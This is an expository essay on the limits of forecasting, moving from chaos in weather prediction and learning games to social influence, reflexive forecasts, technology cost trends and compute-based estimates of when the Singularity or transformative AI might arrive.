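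In the models described so far, sufficiently accurate measurements would let a forecaster predict as far ahead as they liked, even if each improvement extended the horizon only slightly. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that in some systems the horizon instead stays below a fixed limit, however small the initial error, unless that error is exactly zero. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, argues that this is what Lorenz meant in his 1972 talk on whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

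The claim concerns systems with many scales of motion. A storm system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, which contain small eddies. Errors in the storm's position and strength double about every three days. Errors about single clouds double faster, and errors about eddies faster still. Because the scales interact, an error about the eddies soon spreads to the clouds and later to the storm.

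Palmer illustrates the consequence with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes about 10 km wide and ignores differences within each box. Suppose that observations are perfect and the model forecasts storms well for seven days. Engineers then build a bigger computer and halve the width of the boxes. The remaining errors are now confined to smaller features, but errors at that scale grow twice as fast, so the improvement adds 3.5 days instead of another seven. The next halving adds 1.75 days. If the engineers could go on for ever, the total would be

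7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

More generally, if the first step adds T₀ days and each later step adds r times as many as the one before, the total is T₀/(1 − r) days, which is finite whenever r is below 1. Palmer's value of one half for r is illustrative. In the standard theory of three-dimensional turbulence, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to the two-thirds power of its size, so halving the size multiplies the time by about 0.63. With that ratio, a first step of seven days would give a limit of about 19 days. If errors grew equally fast at every scale, r would be 1 and there would be no limit.

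The claim depends on how much energy the small scales contain. If energy falls steeply enough towards smaller scales, small eddies turn over too slowly to impose a limit on prediction. Using values meant to resemble the Earth's atmosphere, Lorenz calculated in 1969 that individual clouds could be predicted at most about an hour ahead, storm systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

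Critics objected that Lorenz's model combined equations for two-dimensional flow with a distribution of energy that does not suit those equations at the scale of weather systems, as Rotunno and Snyder explain in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reports that interactions among many scales can make large-scale motion more predictable, though it too relies on two-dimensional equations. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the full equations of fluid motion have a strict limit of this kind.

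### The two-week limit

Researchers cannot work out from theory how quickly weather forecasts lose accuracy. Lorenz (1975) observed that the first estimates of the rate came from comparing runs of very simple computer models. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early model doubled every five days. Later work with better models changed the limit only modestly. One group estimated that cutting today's initial errors to a tenth would allow useful forecasts of about 15 days outside the tropics. Others found that errors levelled off after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days within them.

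Vonich and Hakim asked whether any starting state would have produced a good long forecast, and searched for one with GraphCast, an AI weather model. GraphCast learned from decades of reanalysis data, reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physical model. For each of 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, they ran GraphCast from the reanalysis and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. They then calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted the numbers slightly and ran the forecast again. They repeated this hundreds of times, fitting the first two days of weather and then gradually longer periods, up to 14 days.

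The adjusted starting states reduced the mean squared error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. The average reduction in typical error, the square root of that measure, is about 63 per cent. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim repeated the work with more precise arithmetic and fitted up to 32 days. A common test counts a forecast as useful while its departures from the seasonal average have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones. These forecasts passed that test for 27.5 days, and some advantage remained until day 33.

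Nobody can yet use this method to forecast next month's weather, because it needs next month's weather as an input. The logistic map shows why hindsight helps so much. Someone who has watched 27 steps can work out the starting value to within about a billionth, because any other start would have led somewhere else, but nobody has that information at step 0. Similarly, Vonich and Hakim's adjustments were about as large as the ordinary errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, so a meteorologist on the morning of the forecast could not have told the good starting state from the many others that fitted the observations.

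Little of the gain carries over to real forecasting. A forecaster could apply the average of all 732 adjustments in advance, but adding it to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent. The adjustments also changed quickly from day to day, so yesterday's would be a poor guide to today's.

Some of the gain came from correcting GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, so this comparison probably understates how much the starting states had improved.

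Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large scales, in which case the atmosphere could be predictable for a month or more. Work on ordinary forecasts gives this idea some support. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that forecasts of weather over tens to hundreds of kilometres may often fail because of errors already present at large scales, rather than errors that spread up from the smallest ones. If so, measuring large weather patterns better would improve today's forecasts more than tracking tiny disturbances would, but it would not show that Lorenz's final limit doesn't exist.

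GraphCast is also poorly suited to testing that limit, because AI weather models lack the fast error growth that causes it. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. In a physics-based model, extremely small differences between two runs grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, whereas in AI models they grow at the same moderate rate as larger differences. The AI models are still chaotic, but they behave more like Lorenz's three equations of 1963 than like his many-scale system of 1969.

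Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the difference to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They first showed this in an artificial system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. AI models trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, made good forecasts but had no butterfly effect. Models of the same design trained on the full data reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

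The researchers then tested Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks that advance a forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour network's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. Small errors in the 1-hour network grew much more like they do in a physical model, and its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of this drop could have a simpler cause, since the 1-hour network takes 24 steps to cover a day and can add a new error at each one. The artificial system is better evidence on this point, because some of its models took equal steps and differed only in which variables they were given.

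Leaving out small motions helps because an AI model can learn their average effect on large ones without following each small motion and its errors. A forecaster who wants only the large pattern may therefore do better with less detail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that the missing detail could matter for rare extremes and long climate simulations.

### Forecasting a path and forecasting statistics

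Chaos prevents long-range forecasts of a system's path, the particular sequence of states it goes through, but it need not prevent forecasts of statistics such as averages and frequencies. Climate consists of such statistics, so it can be forecast further ahead than weather. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day three months from now, but anyone can say that July there will probably be warmer than January.

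On the logistic map, a forecaster with an initial error of 10⁻⁶ knows nothing useful about the value at step 100. But the forecaster can work out that, over a long run, x will be below 0.1 about 20 per cent of the time and between 0.45 and 0.55 only about 6 per cent of the time. The forecaster can also predict that changing the 4 in the rule to 3.9 will prevent any later value from exceeding 0.975. Climate scientists make similar long-run forecasts when they estimate how extra carbon dioxide will change average temperatures.

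This is also why we can study chaos on a computer, even though it rounds every number. The calculated path soon departs from the exact path with the same starting point, but Motter and Campbell explain that it usually stays close for a long time to the exact path from a slightly different starting point. The simulated weather is then wrong for any particular date but typical of the system.

Forecasters use ensembles for the period between the short term, when a system's path is predictable, and the long term, when only its statistics are. An ensemble is many runs of a model from slightly different starting states, which forecasters read together as a probability distribution. *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties* (Lorenz, 2005) explains that because observations contain errors, many states could be the true one, and each leads to its own future. The typical distance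 of these states from their average measures the forecaster's uncertainty.

Fifty runs of the logistic map, all starting within a millionth of 0.2, are within about 0.002 of one another after ten steps, so a single number is a good forecast. After 30 steps they are scattered over the whole range. About ten of the fifty are below 0.1, which matches the long-run frequency, so by then the runs give no more information than the long-run statistics do.

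Weather services typically run about 50 forecasts in this way. If it rains in 35 of them, the chance of rain is roughly 70 per cent. The spread of the forecasts also shows how far ahead the weather can be predicted on that day, which varies a good deal around the two-week average. Palmer says aid agencies used to wait for a disaster before sending food, medicine and shelter, because single forecasts were too unreliable to act on. Now they choose a probability in advance and send aid when the forecast chance of a disaster exceeds it.

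An ensemble is useful only if its spread is realistic. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI models that produce ensembles with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre, ECMWF. Some AI models make their runs differ by adding random numbers inside the model, whereas older systems alter the starting state and parts of the physics. For patterns thousands of kilometres across, the AI ensembles spread out realistically within about half a day. At around 400 km, one of them, NeuralGCM, began with less than a tenth of the expected spread and did not catch up. The other three already had the maximum possible spread at that scale, so there was no growth to observe. All the forecasts began on a single day in June 2021, so this is a small test, but it shows how an ensemble can understate the uncertainty in small features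 while representing it well in large ones.

Even the statistics of a chaotic system can be hard to forecast. AI Impacts points out that the distribution of outcomes may also change chaotically, in which case past frequencies predict later ones poorly.

The date of the Singularity depends on the particular course of events, so it resembles the date of a particular storm more than the average temperature in July. A forecaster can still run a model of AI progress many times from different starting values and collect the dates. Meteorologists trust such ensembles of runs because they know the equations of the atmosphere well and can compare thousands of past forecasts with the weather that followed. Nobody has a similar record for checking a spread of Singularity dates, and if every run uses the same mistaken rule for how AI progresses, the dates may cluster closely in the wrong decade.

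## Social influence, strategic behaviour and forecasts that change events

The course of AI depends on people, companies and governments that watch one another and change their plans in response. In theory, these changes can be chaotic even when they follow very simple rules. Nobody has shown that real economies are chaotic, but an experiment with pop songs shows that social influence can make success hard to predict.

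### Chaos, randomness and path dependence

A social outcome can be unpredictable because it is chaotic, random or path-dependent. A chaotic process follows fixed rules, whereas a random process, such as the decay of a radioactive atom, has several possible outcomes even given a complete description of the present. In a path-dependent process, early events determine which of several lasting outcomes occurs, so the outcome is hard to predict at the start but easy to predict once the process has settled.

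An urn that starts with one red and one blue ball illustrates a process that is random and path-dependent but not chaotic. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls settles down, because one more ball hardly matters once there are thousands. It is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1, so nobody can usefully predict the final share before the first draw, though after a thousand draws it can usually be predicted to within about three percentage points.

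If the date of the Singularity is path-dependent, perhaps because an early accident could lead governments to restrict AI permanently, forecasters will be able to narrow their distributions a great deal once they see which path history has taken. If the date is chaotic, small events will keep disrupting their forecasts.

### Players who learn from one another

The theoretical case for chaos in society comes mostly from game theory, the study of situations in which the best choice depends on what others choose. Economists often assume that players reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. A forecaster who can calculate the equilibrium can then predict what people will do, or at least the probability of each choice. This works only if people who learn from experience reach the equilibrium.

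*Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) models how two players learn rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to play each move at random a third of the time. Both players start with some other mix of moves and adjust it continuously. Each player uses a move more often if it does better than their average against the opponent's current mix, and less often if it does worse.

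A win earned 1 point, a loss subtracted 1 point, and the researchers varied the payoff for a tie. When a tie was worth nothing, the two strategies moved in a regular pattern without ever reaching the equilibrium. When a tie transferred a quarter of a point from one player to the other, some starting mixtures still led to regular motion and others to chaos. When it transferred half a point, the largest Lyapunov exponent was about 0.06, so small errors doubled roughly every 11 units of the model's time. The starting points that led to regular motion and those that led to chaos were so finely mixed that nobody could tell beforehand which behaviour a given start would produce.

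Sato and colleagues argue that chaos in an opponent's learning leaves even a clever player with little to exploit, because it removes the regular pattern that the player could otherwise spot and use. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos.

Most strategic situations offer more than three moves. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) gave two players 50 moves each, with random payoffs. Each player kept a score for every move. After each round, the player reduced all the old scores by a fixed percentage and added what each move would have earned against the opponent's current strategy. The player was then more likely to choose moves with higher scores.

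Galla and Farmer varied how quickly the old scores faded and how strongly the players' interests conflicted. Play tended to settle when memories were short and one player's gain was nearly always the other's loss. With longer memories and weaker conflict, the strategies often cycled or became chaotic. The chaos could involve so many dimensions that no realistic amount of past data would reveal a pattern. Learning rates estimated from experiments with real people fall near or inside the chaotic range, though most of those experiments used small games.

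In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) looked for a simple sign that play will fail to settle. They counted best-reply cycles, in which players who keep choosing the best reply to each other's last move repeat the same sequence of moves. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, paper answers rock, scissors answers paper and rock answers scissors. They then generated 1,000 random games in which each player had 20 possible moves, and ran six learning rules on each game from 100 starting points. In one rule, players tried to anticipate the opponent's next move. Under all six, play failed to settle more often in games where cycles were more prominent.

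Cycles become more common as the number of available moves grows. If the two players' payoffs are unrelated, the formula gives a cycle in one random game in eight when each player has two moves. With 30 moves each, 84 per cent of games have at least one cycle, and players who always make the best reply to their opponent's last move fail to settle about 70 per cent of the time. Cycles are also more common when the players' interests conflict. With 10 moves each and a correlation of −0.7 between their payoffs, only 2.7 per cent of games have no cycles.

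Adding players has a similar effect. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) extended the 50-move model and calculated how quickly players must forget the past for play to settle. When players' payoffs are unrelated, the necessary rate grows with the square root of the number of opponents each player faces, so players in a ten-player game must forget three times as fast as those in a two-player game. The researchers could simulate games with only up to five players and relied on an approximate calculation for larger ones.

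They also found that the kind of unpredictability depends on the players' interests. Play becomes chaotic when the players have conflicting interests and long memories. If their interests agree, play settles on one of several stable outcomes depending on where it started, which is called path dependence. Companies that all gain from a common technical standard may therefore lock in one of several possible standards, while companies that compete for the same customers may never stop adjusting to one another.

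Other theoretical work also gives reason not to assume equilibrium. Wiese and Heinrich (2021), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, showed that the share of random games in which best replies lead to an equilibrium falls towards zero as the number of players or moves grows. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* proves that in some games no learning process can reliably lead players to a Nash equilibrium. Play that never settles may still repeat in a cycle, so neither result implies chaos.

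The main weakness of this work is that real games are not random. Pangallo and colleagues compare it to a calculation by the ecologist Robert May, who showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, and ecologists are still working out why. Human institutions may also be more stable than random games. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) found in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* that quick learners soon settle on a strategy in games where players want to coordinate, and in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where one move is better whatever the other player does. If each AI company does best by moving fast whatever its competitors do, their race may be easier to predict than rock-paper-scissors.

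Experiments with people partly support the learning models. In *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, groups of 12 people played 100 rounds for different payoffs. When a win paid only slightly more than a tie, the groups strayed further from an even mix of the three moves. Learning models predict this, but the Nash equilibrium does not. The result suggests that people adjust to one another roughly as the models assume, but it does not show that the adjustment is chaotic.

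Choices that vary chaotically can still have predictable averages. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) models a large population whose members repeatedly choose between two options, each of which gets worse as more people choose it. The model draws on the El Farol bar problem, in which people enjoy a bar only if fewer than, say, 60 per cent of the population turn up.

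Suppose that 70 per cent go on the first night. If everyone learns slowly, attendance on the next three nights can be 66, 63 and 62 per cent. If they learn ten times as fast, they overshoot, and attendance is 24, almost 100 and then 13 per cent. Bielawski and colleagues proved that fast learning leads to chaos when the two options have different costs, but that average attendance still converges to the equilibrium, here 60 per cent. Each person's odds of going rise after a night below 60 per cent and fall after a night above it, in proportion to the gap. The average cannot stay above 60 per cent, because the odds would then keep falling until the bar emptied.

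A forecaster could therefore predict the bar's average attendance over a year but not its attendance on a particular Friday. The players are still worse off on average when the bar alternates between packed and empty than when it is always 60 per cent full.

### Tests for chaos in economic data

Economists have looked for chaos in real data since the 1980s but have not agreed on whether it is there. One way to estimate a Lyapunov exponent is to find two moments when the economy was in nearly the same state, and measure how quickly its later states moved apart. Such near-repeats are rare. Suppose a state consists of D independent variables, and two states count as close if each variable differs by less than about a tenth of its range. Researchers then need roughly 10^D observations to find a close match for a given state. Fifty years of monthly figures provide 600 observations, too few for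 even three variables.

Economic data are also noisy. Measurement errors and chance events drive similar states apart, just as chaos does, so a test can mistake noise for chaos or miss chaos that the noise hides. The economy's rules also change, whereas a chaotic system in the strict sense follows fixed rules. Two similar months thirty years apart may have had different tax laws, central bank policies and technology.

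As a result, the tests disagree. *Robustness of nonlinearity and chaos tests to measurement error, inference method* (Barnett, Gallant and colleagues, 1995) applied five tests to several measures of the money supply and got different answers for the same data. *Martingales, Nonlinearity, and Chaos* (Barnett and Serletis, 1998) reviews similar disputes about asset prices. *Chaos in Foreign Exchange Markets* (Brooks) found no chaos in ten daily exchange rates against the pound. Earlier work had found strong evidence that the same kind of data were nonlinear, meaning that effects are not proportional to causes. Chaos requires nonlinearity, but many nonlinear systems are not chaotic. Brooks also argues that several reports of chaos in economic data relied on unsuitable methods.

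These negative results are evidence against simple chaos with a few variables, but they are little evidence against the many-dimensional kind that Galla and Farmer found, which looks like noise in any series of realistic length. The distinction matters little in practice to someone who wants a date for the Singularity, because comparing past economic forecasts with what happened shows how far ahead they were useful, whatever made them fail.

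### Running history eight times

Historians see only one course of events, so they cannot tell how easily it might have gone differently. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), got around this by running the same artificial market several times. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers. Participants who listened to a song had to rate it from one to five stars and could then download it.

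The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social-influence condition, they also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group among eight separate "worlds", which all started with the same songs and no downloads. People saw only the download counts from their own world.

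The researchers ran the whole experiment twice and made the download counts more prominent the second time.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7,149 | 7,192 |
| Order of songs in the influence worlds | Random grid | Most downloaded first |
| Chance of listening to the top song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Inequality (Gini) in the influence worlds | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |

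The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the songs' success was. Let mᵢ be song i's share of all downloads in a world, and let S be the number of songs. Then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S).

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all 48 songs do equally well and 47/48, or about 0.98, if one song gets every download. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight influence worlds than in the independent one, which had a coefficient of 0.19 in the second experiment.

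The researchers measured unpredictability by the gap between a song's share of downloads in one world and its share in another. A song with 5 per cent of downloads in one world and 1 per cent in another has a gap of 4 percentage points. They averaged the gaps over all 28 pairs of worlds and then over all 48 songs. For comparison, they split the independent participants at random into two halves, each about as large as an influence world, and repeated the split 1,000 times.

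In both experiments, songs' success was less predictable with social influence. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that unpredictability was about 50 per cent higher in the second experiment than in the first, though a difference that large could arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The songs' appeal still mattered. Those that did best in the independent condition rarely did very badly under social influence, and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

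More research on the songs or the listeners' tastes could not have removed this uncertainty, because the worlds had the same songs and statistically identical audiences. They differed only in who happened to arrive when and what they chose. Early downloads attracted more listeners, much as early draws fill the urn with one colour. Inequality and unpredictability levelled off during the experiments, which suggests path dependence and gives no sign of chaos.

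Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants. Inequality in the influence worlds was about the same as before, but different songs succeeded. An acoustic ballad that had finished in the bottom half of six of the eight teenage worlds came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. A forecaster could have predicted the new market's inequality much better than its leading songs.

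Social influence may be stronger in real markets than in Music Lab, because advertising and reviews add to it and people discuss what they like. It also depends on how people find their options. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the Music Lab data and concluded that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, argue from a later experiment that social influence need not make a market unpredictable.

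The Music Lab researchers also tested the effect of false information about popularity. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) describes an experiment with 12,207 participants in which the researchers inverted the song chart, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false ranking became partly true, as people downloaded songs more when they seemed popular and less when they seemed unpopular. But the market as a whole did not stay inverted, in part because the very best songs recovered.

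### Forecasts that change what they predict

A reflexive forecast changes the behaviour it predicts. It may help make itself true, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money and the bank fails. It may also make itself false, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers to other roads.

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can sometimes be correct even if people react to it. The forecaster has to predict the reaction and publish the number that will be right once people have responded. If R(P) is the outcome when forecast P is public, the forecaster needs a P for which R(P) = P.

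Simon applied this to elections. Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote without a forecast. For each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50 per cent, the candidate loses a quarter of a point because some supporters no longer bother to vote. A forecast of 60 per cent would then produce a result of 57.5 per cent, but a forecast of 58 per cent would be correct, since 60 − 0.25 × (58 − 50) = 58.

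A correct forecast must exist if forecasts and outcomes share the same fixed range, here 0 to 100, and small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump. Plotted against the forecast, the outcome forms an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side. The curve must cross or touch the diagonal where the outcome equals the forecast.

If the response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, every possible forecast can be wrong. Suppose AI developers need eight more years to reach the Singularity, but the government will permanently halt their work if an official forecast puts it less than ten years away. Any forecast under ten years triggers the halt, so the Singularity doesn't arrive as forecast. If the forecast is ten years or more, the work continues and the Singularity arrives after eight years, earlier than forecast.

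More than one forecast can also be correct. In the bank example, a forecast of failure and a forecast of survival might each come true if people trusted it. The forecaster then helps to choose the outcome, and accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either forecast.

The greatest practical difficulty is that forecasters rarely know how people will react to a forecast. Suppose investors expect the Singularity in 2070, but their current plans would bring it about in 2060. Suppose also that for each year a credible forecast falls before 2070, they invest enough extra money to bring the event forward by six months. Publishing a forecast of 2060 would then move the event to 2055, and the only forecast that would prove correct is 2050. If each year moved the event by only three months, the correct forecast would be about 2057. A forecaster who understood the technology perfectly but misjudged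 the investors could therefore miss the correct forecast by about seven years.

Forecasts could also delay the Singularity if they frightened governments into restricting AI or discouraged people from funding it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave Britain's Science Research Council a pessimistic report on AI, and British funding for the field fell sharply afterwards. It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the report, since the funders could see for themselves that the field had disappointed. It is similarly hard to measure how much today's forecasts influence investment, because investors see both the forecasts and the AI systems they are based on.

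### Predicting when without predicting who

The history of invention gives some reason to think that it is easier to predict when something will be invented than who will invent it first. People working separately have often made the same discovery at about the same time. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. If Bell had given up, someone else would probably have produced a telephone within a few years.

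Suppose 20 teams are working independently on the same invention, and each has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding in any year. A guess at which team will succeed first has a 1 in 20 chance of being right. But the chance that at least one team succeeds within ten years is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if only one team were trying. Much of the luck that decides which team succeeds first has little effect on when the invention arrives.

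This calculation needs a good estimate of each team's chance of success. If that chance is 0.2 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent, the probability that at least one team succeeds within ten years falls from 98 to 33 per cent. Lists of simultaneous discoveries do not provide this estimate, because they leave out everything that people could have discovered but did not. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 people who each reach blindly for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Two or more people would reach for about 26 per cent of the apples, and nobody would reach for about 37 per cent. Simultaneous discoveries can therefore be common even while many other discoveries remain within reach for years.

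The laws of heredity are an example of both. Gregor Mendel published them in 1866, and other scientists largely ignored them until 1900, when three botanists reported similar results within months of one another. The discovery had been possible for at least 34 years by then, though someone who looked only at 1900 might think it had come when it was due.

The teams must also be independent. A war, a recession or an international ban on large AI projects would slow all of them at once. Social influence can also make them less independent. If AI companies copy whichever method currently looks most successful, as Music Lab's listeners chose songs near the top of the chart, 20 companies may have little more chance of finding a different method than one. If all of them are waiting for the same thing, such as cheaper computing power, the date depends mainly on when it arrives.

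## Turning a technology trend into a date

Computing has become cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades, and so have many other technologies. This regularity is the best evidence that technological change is predictable. To get a date from a trend, a forecaster has to decide what level it must reach before the event happens. For the Singularity, that level is much harder to estimate than the trend.

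### How far ahead cost trends hold

Moore's law is usually stated as the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip will double every two years. Many other technologies also improve exponentially, though usually more slowly. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) asked how far ahead a forecaster can trust such trends. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, a drop by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. Nuclear power appeared at about the same time, but its electricity became two or three times more expensive.

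Their model is a random walk with drift. If y(t) is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here μ is the average yearly change. For solar modules it is about −0.10, so they get roughly 10 per cent cheaper each year. The term n(t) is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage makes modules 20 per cent more expensive than expected this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20 per cent. The usual alternative is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and expect the cost to return to it. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

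To forecast τ years ahead, they take the latest log cost and add τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. Future shocks and a wrong estimate of the trend both cause errors:

- Each future shock adds K² to the variance of the error, so τ years of shocks add K²τ.
- An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies that average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², so the uncertain trend adds K²τ²/m.

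The variance of the forecast error is therefore

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The table gives this variance in units of K².

| Years ahead (τ) | 5 years of past changes | 30 years of past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 30 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 33.3 |

When a forecaster looks as far ahead as the record goes back, uncertainty about the trend accounts for half the variance, and beyond that point it accounts for more than half. A short record also gives a poor estimate of K, which raises the expected squared error, measured relative to that estimate, by a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). With five years of changes, this factor is 2.

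Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date as if later data were unknown. They used the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, plastics, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes in cost. The squared errors grew with forecast length much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. The match is less impressive because they chose the size of this carry-over to fit the errors, but a single value worked for almost all 20 forecast lengths.

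More past data improved the forecasts, at least up to 16 years of it, the most that could be tested properly. Old data would have helped little if the underlying trends had changed often. At the longest range, though, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

The choice of technologies makes the method look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster does not know in advance whether a new technology will clearly improve.

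For solar modules they had 33 years of price changes, and they forecast from 2013 that the price in 2030 had about a 5 per cent chance of being higher than in 2013. Their figures imply a median of about 15 cents a watt for 2030, with a 95 per cent range from 2 cents to just over a dollar. The typical error is a factor of 2.8, and on trend the price takes about ten years to fall by that much. The date when the price reaches 15 cents is therefore uncertain by roughly a decade either way, even with a long record and a known target.

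### Time or experience

Wright's law relates cost to experience. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, turned this into a forecasting model:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = ω[x(t) − x(t − 1)] + η(t),

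where x is the logarithm of cumulative production, ω measures how strongly cost responds to it, and η is a random shock. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate, x rises by the same amount r every year, and the equation becomes Moore's law with μ = ωr.

For most of the 51 products that Lafond and colleagues studied, cumulative production grew at a fairly steady rate, so forecasts from the two laws were about equally accurate. Their test also favored Wright's law somewhat, because it used actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

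The laws give different dates if the growth rate of production changes. Suppose that cumulative production grows by 40 per cent a year and that each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent. The cost then falls to a tenth in about 21 years. If production growth slows to 20 per cent a year, Wright's law gives 39 years, while a forecaster who extrapolates the earlier yearly fall in cost still expects 21. Wright's law is the better guide here only if production causes the fall in cost. The cause is partly the reverse, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

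### Distance to the threshold

To turn a trend into a date, the forecaster divides the remaining distance by the yearly progress. For a quantity that grows exponentially, both are logarithms:

years remaining = log(threshold ÷ current level) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

Suppose, for illustration, that the largest AI training run so far used 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Suppose also that the Singularity would begin once a run reached an unknown threshold between 10²⁹ and 10³⁵ operations.

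| Growth in computing power | Date if 10²⁹ is enough | Date if 10³⁵ is necessary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 3.3 years from now | 13.3 years from now | 10 years |
| Twofold a year | 6.6 years from now | 26.6 years from now | 20 years |

If the threshold is uncertain by six orders of magnitude, the date is uncertain by 10 years at fourfold annual growth and by 20 years at twofold. Better data on current training runs would hardly help, because getting the current level wrong by a factor of two moves the date by only six months at fourfold growth. An error in the growth rate matters more when the threshold is far away. Reducing growth from fourfold to twofold adds about three years to the near date in the table and 13 to the far one.

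Better algorithms bring the threshold closer by reducing the computing power that a given ability requires. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in computing power, this shrinks the gap by a factor of about 14 a year, so a gap of six orders of magnitude closes in only about five years.

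The best-known forecast of this kind is a model Ajeya Cotra built in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra took possible thresholds from biology. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 32 years, and a machine that learned as efficiently as a person might need about that many. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all animals in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations, which might be the number needed to find intelligence by blind search.

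These extremes are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Closing that gap would take about 28 years at fourfold annual growth and 56 at twofold. Cotra gave most weight to estimates between them, based on brain size and the amount of data that neural networks need. Adding trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms gave a median date of around 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040, partly because a less capable system than first imagined now seemed sufficient. That part of the change was not based on a new measurement of the threshold.

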